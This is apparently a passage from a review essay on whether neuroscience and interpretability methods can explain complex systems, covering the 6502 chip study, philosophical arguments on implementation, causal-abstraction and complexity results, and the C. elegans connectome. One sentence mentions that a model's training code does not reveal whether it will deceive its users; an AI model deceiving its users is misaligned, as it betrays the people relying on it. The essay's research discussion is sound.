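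Their main score was average precision, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.01 for random guessing when causes are that rare. On Donkey Kong, the trained network averaged 0.48, while Granger causality averaged 0.13 on the same pairs. The network was trained only on Donkey Kong but did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders. So some of the trouble in 2017 came from poor tools, and the chip has become useful for improving them, as Jonas and Kording hoped. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the chip among datasets for testing methods of finding causes.

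The improved method still doesn't explain the processor. It needed the correct answers for half the chip, and nobody has the equivalent for half a brain. Its output is a list of pairs of transistors in which one affects the other, so someone would still have to notice that certain pairs belong to an adder. The correct list also changes as the chip runs. When Wang and Kording disturbed one transistor at half-cycle 960, it affected a large part of the chip, but disturbing it at half-cycle 704 affected almost nothing.

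The complaint about naive methods is therefore fair, but it does not refute the study's main claim, because the proposed improvements all involve something besides more data: a controlled task, a guess about the modules or a set of known answers.

### Whether a chip's layers hide what its parts are for

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison with the brain was "provocative, but misleading". The same processor can run many programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and that hardware changes whenever an animal learns. Brains also vary more than chips and have more spare circuits to compensate for damage.

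Jonas and Kording answered such objections by arguing that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer modules. Brains also share some features with chips. They may have clock-like rhythms, and cells with very different responses sit side by side in the same area. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect their methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

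*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist who admires the 2017 study but doubts the analogy, points out that engineers design computers in layers that connect only through fixed interfaces. Under this "abstraction segregation", the people who lay out transistors and the people who write games don't need to think about each other's work. The 6502 is an extreme case. Donkey Kong came out in 1981, six years after the chip, so the game could not have influenced the position or purpose of any transistor, and there was little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen.

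Neural networks acquire their parts differently. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation estimates how much each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error, so every weight changes according to how well the whole network performs. Brains may not use backpropagation, but development and learning also change them gradually while they keep working, and neither process can redesign one region from scratch while keeping its interface fixed. The essay tentatively suggests that this kind of adjustment ties the inside of a system to the things the system deals with.

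If so, researchers should be able to find units in brains and trained networks that track recognisable things, and sometimes to change behaviour predictably by manipulating them. They have done both. Some human neurons respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, surgeons can evoke vivid experiences by applying small currents to the brain, and experimenters can erase particular memories in animals. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) cites units that track cats in vision models and gender in early language models, though it adds that many computations are better understood as spread over many units.

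This good argument limits the chip result more than any other. Tuning curves could fail badly on a processor and still be informative about a brain, because only the brain's units have been adjusted to the world. But the argument mostly defends correlation as evidence. A few of the chip's transistors were also strongly tuned to brightness, and an experimenter couldn't tell from their tuning curves that the tuning was irrelevant. An experimenter who finds a similar curve in a network has more reason to take it seriously, but still has to intervene to find out whether the network uses that unit.

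Even real tuning can be a poor guide to what matters for performance. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews several studies that compared the tuning of individual units with how well a network performed its task. Tuning mattered far less than its prominence in neuroscience would suggest, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. These networks were trained end to end, and the layered-design argument predicts that tuning should be most meaningful in such systems.

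A system without layers is also harder to explain. Engineers can explain an adder without mentioning silicon because its designers made sure that the physics of the transistors wouldn't interfere with the logic. Nothing guarantees this in a system that adjusts itself as a whole. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that no person designed. A program modelled on natural selection generated configurations for a reprogrammable chip, scored each by how the physical chip behaved, and varied the most successful ones. It produced a circuit of 100 cells or fewer that could tell two tones apart. Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, so an engineer reading the wiring diagram would have dismissed them as irrelevant, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value.

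So a system without sealed layers may be easier to correlate with the world but harder to explain one part at a time. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* similarly argues that neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the environment, and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing them, but cannot explain a brain or a language model as crisply as one can explain how turning a key starts an engine. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) is more hopeful about the future, but it also says that current explanations of language models usually cover only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons.

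### What the chip's reverse engineers already knew

James and his colleagues reverse-engineered the 6502 from photographs and produced a working copy, so the chip is clearly not beyond people with full access and enough patience. But the team had relevant knowledge before they took the first photograph, which makes their success a less serious problem for the 2017 study than it may seem.

The people who reconstructed the chip from photographs knew that the shapes they saw were transistors and wires, and they knew what a transistor does. They also knew how chips of that period built logic gates, so they could fill in the pull-ups missing from the photographs. They knew the chip was a processor, had a list of the instructions it was supposed to obey, and could test their copy with games that would run only if it was right. Neuroscientists have no such list for the brain and no agreed view of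 what its circuits are for.

The netlist derived from the photographs is enough to run the chip but not to explain it. Explaining it also takes someone who knows what to look for. Jonas and Kording point out that many electrical engineering students know several ways of building each module. Such a student could recognise an adder in the netlist even in an unfamiliar form.

The objection is true, but it supports the study. Photographs and wiring were enough for people who already had a theory of how computers work. Without such a theory, statistical methods recovered very little, even from the same wiring and perfect recordings.

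*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, agrees that the techniques would have failed on the chip however much data they gathered, but focuses more on how closely the chip's data resembled a brain's. Many neuroscientists believe that brains work quite differently from digital computers. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and others have argued that the brain must have the architecture of a classical computer, even though nobody knows how neurons could provide it. Since the 6502 is a classical computer and its recordings look a lot like those from brains, recordings of this sort can't show that Gallistel is wrong.

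The recordings can't show whether Gallistel is right, since a brain that worked on quite different principles would presumably produce similar data. If the same recordings fit two opposite views of what a brain is, neuroscience seems to lack theory rather than access, though the post doesn't say so outright. Evidence for Gallistel's view has to come from elsewhere, such as from what animals can remember and compute.

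A reader's comment under the post gives a more practical version. Most transistors in a smartphone work as switches, so one can ignore their detailed physics, but a few work as amplifiers, and for those the details matter. The commenter speculates that the brain may be similar, with perhaps 1% of it needing detailed simulation. But nobody can tell which 1% without already having a good idea of how the brain works.

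*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge on a real neural circuit, made up of fewer than a hundred neurons, that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. Its author first worked out the circuit's effective layout. A computer then searched for and found connection strengths that made the circuit behave as a ring attractor, in which a single bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons like a compass needle. The resulting model reproduced the behaviour of the biological circuit. The wiring constrained the answer, but the researcher had to supply the idea of a ring attractor, much as an engineer studying a chip supplies the idea of an adder.

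The chip result does not show that theory was all that was missing. Even an expert theorist would have to examine the 6502 to find where it keeps its accumulator. The right kind of knowledge also need not be a theory. The network that Wang and Kording trained had no concept of a processor, but it learned to recognise causes from several hundred recorded stretches of a processor's activity.

### One chip among several machines

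Jonas and Kording studied only one old processor, the 6502. Other researchers reached similar conclusions by other methods, both earlier and at about the same time, though some used stories or diagrams rather than experiments.

The most impressive case involves living neurons. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir and colleagues, 2009) describes a small Lego robot with a large random network of cultured cortical neurons placed between its two ultrasonic sensors and its wheels. Every five seconds, the apparatus stimulated the network at one of two sites, depending on which sensor was nearer to an obstacle. A program used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to determine which side the obstacle was on, then steered the robot away. The robot avoided every obstacle for 25 minutes.

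Marom and colleagues then imagined a physiologist who has complete recordings but wrongly hypothesizes that the network signals the obstacle's side by its overall firing rate, regardless of which neuron fires when. They trained a classifier on the total number of spikes in each five-millisecond slice and tested it on responses not used in training. It identified the correct side about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The steering program never used the overall rate, yet most physiologists would be pleased with this result and might well announce that they had found the neural code.

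The hypothesis was partly right, because the firing rate did contain the information. But the physiologist wrongly assumed that the robot used whatever a classifier could read. An intervention could have exposed this mistake. If an experimenter had changed the order of the first spikes but kept the totals the same, the robot would have started turning the wrong way.

Marom and colleagues expected critics to dismiss their robot as a single esoteric case, and replied that one case is enough to refute the naive belief that a model which predicts well has captured the design. The same reply applies to the chip study. A single well-understood system on which standard methods fail disproves the claim that those methods, given enough data, will always yield understanding. It doesn't show how often the methods fail, or whether they fail on brains.

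*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is a story about specialists who investigate a desktop computer. One puts electrodes all over the motherboard, another photographs the heat from its parts, and a third examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. They publish many papers and learn the useful skill of diagnosing a broken disk controller by comparing 25 healthy machines with 25 faulty ones, but they never find out how a computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms, comparable to circuit theory in engineering. The story is weak evidence because Brown made up the specialists' findings, whereas Jonas and Kording got theirs by analysing a real machine.

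Zanin and Papo (2016), in *The ACE Brain*, compare two computer designs from the 1940s without simulating either. In John von Neumann's EDVAC, a central controller activates only the units that a calculation needs. In Alan Turing's ACE, as they describe it, every unit receives the data and computes something at every step, and the machine passes on only the result it needs. If a neuroscientist drew a line between any two units whose activity is related, the lines would form a clean path from input to output in EDVAC, but in ACE they would connect almost everything, including units whose results the machine throws away.

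Zanin and Papo think the brain is more like ACE, because it has no central controller and can't completely switch off regions it doesn't need. If so, a scan that shows the auditory areas active during a visual task may mean only that those areas received the data. Unlike a study of one chip, the comparison shows that the same method can be informative about one computer and misleading about another, depending on an architecture the researcher doesn't know in advance.

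Testing the methods on many systems, and on ones more like brains, would help. Lindsay proposes artificial neural networks. Their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and researchers can train as many networks as they like. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know the right answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, as Jonas and Kording could have done when they matched components to known signals.

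When the right answer isn't known, Lindsay grades a method by what its results lead to. Results that nobody can interpret get the lowest grade. Results that suggest an intuition but no experiment rank higher, followed by results that suggest a definite experiment. The highest grade goes to results whose experiment comes out as predicted. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should improve the network's accuracy. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and to publish every outcome, including failures.

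This would expose the flaw in the hypothesis of the physiologist with the robot, which predicts the wrong result when the spike order changes. It would be less useful for brain rhythms, which ordinary artificial networks don't have, so the chip remains the better test there. Interpretability researchers have since also returned to known answers, testing their tools on small networks whose workings they had already established. But a method can earn Lindsay's top grade without explaining much. Removing the noise patterns might improve the digit network exactly as predicted, and the researchers still wouldn't know how it distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

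## Theoretical arguments that parts do not fix a theory

Particular methods failed on the microprocessor and the robot, but a better method might have done better. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue more generally that no method could derive a theory of what a system is doing from a complete account of its parts. A few of their arguments would rule out understanding if their premises were true. The others leave it possible with assumptions that the parts don't supply.

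### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, then enlarges it until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, and never anything that explains a perception. In steps:

1. If a machine's parts produced perception, someone who inspected all of them would find something that explains it.
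2. A visitor to the mill finds only parts pushing one another.
3. So the parts of a machine don't produce perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts.

The 6502 is a counterexample to the assumption that inspecting a system would reveal the explanation of what it does. A visitor to an enlarged chip would see switches opening and closing as the chip added two numbers, but would not recognise the addition without a description in terms of bits and carries.

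A defender of Leibniz can reply that perception is not like addition. Someone who knows binary arithmetic, and which wires stand for which digits, can derive from the wiring that the chip must add. But even a complete account of how a brain tells red from green seems to leave open why seeing red feels like anything. Philosophers disagree about whether that gap is real. Either way, it concerns conscious experience, not procedural questions such as how a system recognises a dog or chooses its next word. For those questions, the mill shows only that a visitor needs a theory to interpret the parts.

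### One explanation, many materials

Hilary Putnam's 1975 essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* describes a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on a side. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on a side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometric explanation is that the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is too long for the round hole. This explanation assumes that the peg and the board are rigid but leaves out what they are made of. One could instead list the position and velocity of every atom and calculate every path the peg might take. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the relevant facts.

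Jerry Fodor generalized the point in *Special Sciences* (1974), using the example of Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. Money can take the form of coins, shells, banknotes or cheques, which share no physical property that could appear in a law of physics. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Marr's child adding with a pencil is another example. An explanation in economics or psychology includes only what all the realizations share. A complete description of one realization doesn't show which of its properties are shared, so it is not yet an explanation.

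This argument is sound, but it leaves open the possibility that someone could work out the explanation by starting from the atoms. An investigator who could alter everything might replace the wood with steel and find that the peg still doesn't fit the round hole, then round off its corners and find that it does. A few such experiments would show that shape is what matters, provided the investigator thought to vary it. Being able to alter the system is therefore more useful here than any description of it.

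Multiple realizability concerns many systems that share one theory. Interpretability researchers have more reason to worry about one system that fits many theories, which Putnam later argued is the usual case.

### A rock that runs a program

The later argument comes from an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it and replies. A finite-state automaton is a set of states with a rule for which state follows which. Suppose, for an invented example, that a heater's controller has three states:

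- Heating is followed by Resting.
- Resting is followed by Heating.
- Fault is followed by Resting.

Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. Putnam assumes that radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. Let r1 be the collection of states it passes through in the first minute, r2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to r6. Define Heating as "r1 or r3 or r5" and Resting as "r2 or r4 or r6". The rock then alternates between Heating and Resting each minute, just like a controller that starts in Heating. The same method works for other objects and other automata, so Putnam concludes that nearly everything carries out every computation of this kind. If having a mind consisted of carrying out the right computation, a rock would have a mind.

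Chalmers objects that Putnam has reproduced only a trace, the sequence of states on one run, whereas the automaton's rule also covers what would have happened otherwise. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither of Putnam's groups. Also, nothing in the rock corresponds to Fault. Some physical state has to count as Fault, and if the rock were in that state, it would have to go on to Resting. One could choose being heated to 200 degrees, but nothing ensures that a hot rock will turn next into r2, r4 or r6. Many readers object instead that "r1 or r3 or r5" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because it is hard to say objectively which states are natural.

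Chalmers then shows that a slightly more complicated object can meet even this requirement. It needs a clock, meaning any part that reliably steps through a sequence, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where somebody sets it. For the heater, the labels could be:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | Heating | Resting | Heating | Resting |
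| Dial at 2 | Fault | Resting | Heating | Resting |

Setting the dial to 2 and starting the clock produces Fault followed by Resting, as the rule requires. As long as the clock keeps running, every transition is correct, including untried ones. The clock and dial therefore implement the heater's controller and, by the same method, any other automaton that takes no input.

Taking a system's inputs into account does less to determine which computation it implements than one might expect. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives with another that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the simple machine is given a dial and a record of all its inputs, each history of inputs leaves a different record, so one can label each record with the state that the prime-tester would have reached. The simple machine then implements the prime-tester under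 these labels. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but accepts it.

The remedy is to require that states have parts, as in what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton, where each state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and must change in response to the others as the automaton's rule specifies. Eight one-bit components can form 256 combinations, and the system would have to change correctly from every one, even if a typical run visits only five. A rock does not satisfy a complex rule of this sort, and very few physical systems do.

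Putnam's argument thus proves that even a perfect recording leaves open which computation produced it. This limit applies to Jonas and Kording's recordings of games starting up. But full internal access also lets a researcher put a system into states it has never been in and observe what follows, which is the evidence Chalmers asks for.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This may matter for consciousness, if a system's experience depends only on what actually happens in it. It matters less for explanation, because an account of a single run can't be used to predict or repair anything.

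Shagrir points out a difficulty that Chalmers's reply does not resolve, which is that one system may implement several automata at the same time. The gates of the 6502 are a simple example. Engineers read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If they reversed this, every NAND gate would be a NOR gate and vice versa. Both readings hold for all possible inputs, so no experiment on a gate by itself can decide between them. Engineers choose a reading by looking at how the chip connects to programs and a television.

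### Any network, any algorithm

Interpretability researchers often use an approach called causal abstraction, in which they propose an algorithm, then check whether altering the network has the same effect as altering the algorithm. This test goes well beyond traces, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it is far too easy to pass.

One of their tasks is to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". A candidate algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. To test it, researchers run the network on this sentence and on another in which the giver is named first. They then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from the second run into the first.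 If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

To find the part that holds the variable, researchers first train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations **h** in new coordinates. They then compute φ(**h**), replace some of the coordinates with those from the other run, and convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. In most studies φ is linear, roughly a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

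Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
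- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input from its activations, provided that no two inputs produce the same activations. The map can then select activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Researchers may therefore credit the network with computation that the map performs.

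The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned to complete the sentences. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. With randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, the accuracy was 100%. On a simpler task, in which a small network judged whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both, the most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network. However, one deliberately odd algorithm for that task, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too weak.

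The experiments tested these alignments by intervening, so Chalmers's requirement about states that did not occur does not rule them out. Requiring each variable to occupy its own separate group of units, as Chalmers does for physical regions, would exclude such elaborate maps. But networks often spread one piece of information over many units, and this strict rule generally gave the worst scores. Linear maps are a compromise between the strict rule and the elaborate maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

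That pattern makes linear maps look like the right choice, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Some linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have been learning the task. One of their additional experiments offers a better safeguard. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Such tests can often expose a map that merely memorises its examples. An untrained network is also a useful null model, a comparison system that cannot have learned the claimed structure. Neither check proves that only one algorithm fits, and researchers who searched small networks exhaustively did find many rival explanations.

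### A computation in code

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, consider a system whose states do not visibly resemble the computation at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. Choose a secret odd number *p*, here 101, and encrypt a bit *m* as:

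c = m + 2r + pq

The numbers *r* and *q* are random, and *r* is small. Decryption consists of dividing the encrypted number by 101. The remainder is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

With r = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 714. With r = 5 and q = 12, it becomes 1,223. Adding the two gives 1,937, which leaves a remainder of 18 and so decrypts to 0. Multiplying them gives 873,222, which leaves 77 and decrypts to 1. The 6502's one-bit adder produces the same two outputs when it adds 1 and 1, a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. Practical schemes use enormous numbers and keep the remainders from growing too large, but they also build any calculation out of steps like these.

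An investigator who recorded every intermediate state of this machine would see only large numbers. The same bit appears as 714 one time and 1,223 another, and whether the number is odd or even reveals nothing about the bit's value. The argument is that a system can compute systematically with information that an observer has no feasible way to read, so reading a system's states can't be a reliable way to learn what it computes.

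This is correct for encrypted machines, and it comes closer than the other arguments to demonstrating a barrier. But encryption usually hides only the data and the key, and whoever runs the computer can still see which additions and multiplications it performs. A language model also differs from an encrypted machine because its later layers must turn activations into readable words. Any decoding this requires must be somewhere in the weights, where researchers can look for it. Lampinen and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar practical pressures may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

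They also describe a milder problem in ordinary networks. They trained a small network to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard, until it did both perfectly on new examples. The easy property accounted for over half of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. A standard analysis that looks for the directions of greatest variation found the easy property and almost missed the hard one. Networks trained on both properties also looked like networks trained only on the easy one when compared by the similarity of their activations.

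Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually intervene on what they have already found. Knowing the network's behaviour does help. A researcher who knew that it classified by two properties would notice that the easy property explained only half of its behaviour, and could look for the rest. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that analysing activations can give some understanding, but doubt that it will readily give a complete one.

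### What it costs to find a circuit

Even if a network has a short, plain explanation, finding it may take too long. Researchers often look for the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce some behaviour on its own. Testing one candidate set is quick, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether any method could avoid searching through all these subsets.

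Many questions of this kind cannot be answered efficiently, on the standard assumption that P is not equal to NP. Deciding whether a small enough set of neurons reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, so under that assumption no algorithm can do it for all networks in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input puts the problem in a class believed to be harder still. The difficulty remains if the network is shallow, if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest, or if the method is allowed to fail occasionally. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already found that understanding neural circuits is similarly hard, even after removing many of the practical obstacles.

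One of the easy questions is which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. A tuning curve measures roughly this, and tuning curves were among the most misleading results in the microprocessor experiment.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is another easy problem, and a more useful one. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential to it. The circuit may also contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which deletes components whose removal has little effect, succeeds because it finds circuits like these. This would also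 explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

These theorems are about the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. Some of the hard problems can also be translated into the satisfiability problem, which is just as hard in principle but which existing software handles reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Research on better methods continues with *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

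The argument also assumes that understanding requires finding the smallest circuit. Engineers understand the 6502 through their knowledge of adders and registers, without having calculated the smallest set of transistors that can draw the first frame of Donkey Kong. An automated search needs similar prior knowledge. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), circuit discovery in large language models can generally find only algorithms that somebody specified beforehand.

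### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that there is no short description to find, which would make the search pointless. They expect that most of what a network learns about a complicated world can't be compressed much, so people could understand only the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. As evidence, they note that in 2019 researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even small networks that read handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people could follow. Optimists often point out that a gas has too many molecules to track, yet temperature and pressure describe it well. Lillicrap and Kording reply that molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects of experience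 from long ago.

The argument rules out a short description that could replace the network, but it is weaker against a short account of how the network works. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page, but a page is enough to explain that the articles are in alphabetical order and refer to one another. Similarly, researchers might learn how a network stores and retrieves facts about balloons without being able to list all those facts. This is possible only if the procedure can be separated from the facts. That may not be true in Go, where good judgement about a position seems to consist of a great many small patterns.

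Explaining a network by its learning rule also leaves out a lot. The same training code can produce a chess player or a translator, depending on the data, and knowing the code doesn't reveal whether a particular model will deceive its users. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand such networks. They suggest that researchers might look for a proof if such understanding is impossible, but they don't offer one.

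In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish the complaint that training a network doesn't provide an explanation of it from the complaint that the explanation, once found, may not be simple. Later analysis may resolve the first. Chirimuuta thinks the second is enough to prevent understanding, because equations with very many non-linear terms would be unintelligible even if researchers could write them all down. Crook and Kästner answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that people have some understanding when they can make rough predictions without calculating, answer a range of questions and say which interventions would work. They also argue that a model that is hard to understand can still help people understand the brain. This last argument is of little help when people want to understand the network itself, but the point about degrees still applies.

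### The case for looking at the parts

An explanation still needs the parts. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to real components, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations within that mechanism. A model that doesn't meet these conditions may still predict very well. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely fitted the electrical pulse of a neuron. Craver holds that the equations alone didn't explain how the cell membrane lets charged atoms through, and that explaining this required discovering the channels the atoms pass through.

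This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from multiple realizability that psychology can ignore the brain. Chalmers's two machines both always output 0, and only someone who looks inside can tell that one is testing for primes. But Kaplan and Craver state what a finished explanation must satisfy, and they don't claim that a list of components will suggest the variables.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which says that a network that answers correctly on new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. They argue that such a network must have picked up regularities in its training data and formed internal structure to use them, and that this structure causes its answers. They call an explanation that gives the same outputs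 as the network faithful only if its intermediate steps also closely match the activations at each layer.

This gives researchers a target, and a reason to expect one in networks that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the reason is weaker for networks that have memorised their answers or rely on many unreliable shortcuts. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues also poses a problem for the definition of faithfulness. To decide whether a step in an explanation matches a layer's activations, researchers need a map between them, and if any map is allowed, every algorithm will match. The hypothesis therefore has to limit which maps are allowed.

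Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such assumptions are unavoidable. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anyone who uses it has already assumed that features are linear and that few are active at once, although the method appears to rely on the data alone.

A network might depend on alien concepts, which no explanation could make intelligible to humans. The weaker form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They consider this a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability and explicitly leave it to others to argue for or refute.

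### Which arguments rule understanding out

None of these arguments shows that a brain or a trained network is impossible to understand. Lillicrap and Kording's argument would come close if the procedures in such systems were inseparable from a mass of incompressible detail, and so would the existence of many alien concepts, but both are conjectures. Encryption and the complexity theorems do establish limits, but narrower ones. Encryption limits access to data that somebody has deliberately hidden. The theorems limit fast methods guaranteed to work on every network, and a particular network may be far easier to understand than the worst case.

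The remaining arguments show that understanding a system takes more than its parts. Leibniz's visitor needs a description of what the parts are doing, and whoever studies Putnam's peg needs the concept of shape. The rock and the theorem about alignment maps show that there must be limits on what counts as a match. Researchers can't find these limits by inspecting the system, but they can test them, for example by trying an explanation on new names or on an untrained network. A limit is too loose if it lets the explanation succeed on the untrained network as well.

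## Nervous systems whose wiring is completely mapped

For a few small animals, biologists have wiring diagrams about as complete as the 6502's netlist. Nobody designed these nervous systems, so there is no schematic to consult, but researchers can compare what they infer from the wiring with what the living neurons do. Their access is still partial. A connectome usually records how many synapses (contact points where one neuron signals to another) connect each pair of neurons. As Olah noted, it leaves out how strong the synapses are and whether they excite or inhibit.

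### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections, traced from electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reported that a major gap remained among the neurons of the ventral cord, and that attempts to complete the diagram had assumed without justification that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of others. The paper described wiring diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but possibly not sufficient.

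Researchers have used the map to work out how some sensations lead to movements, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes experiments with light-activated neurons that identified cells controlling the rhythm of the worm's movement. But the map did not lead to a working account of the worm's behaviour, largely because it omits details of how neurons affect each other. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength, and predictions of whether a connection excites or inhibits can be wrong. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY, but excites it because AFD also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like messenger. Other chemicals strengthen some connections and weaken others, so one wiring diagram can contain several possible circuits. Neuropeptides can also drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that the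 sender doesn't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this signalling separately.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much these omissions matter. They engineered worms in which every neuron contained a protein that light could activate and another that glowed more brightly when the neuron was active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron for a fraction of a second, watched the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

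Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity by any route. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a similar one for having no connection. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

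Since signals also travel by indirect routes, Randi and colleagues compared their measurements with a simulation of the whole network. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts and estimated the signs from gene expression. They measured the agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than giving every pair the average response. The simulation scored below 0. They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only connections in the diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor. Not knowing the true strengths and signs therefore probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though the fit relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons respond.

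Some of the rest came from signalling outside synapses. In 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts neuropeptide release, signals matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should hardly have reacted. All three have receptors for RID's neuropeptides, and in the mutants their responses were weak or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants.

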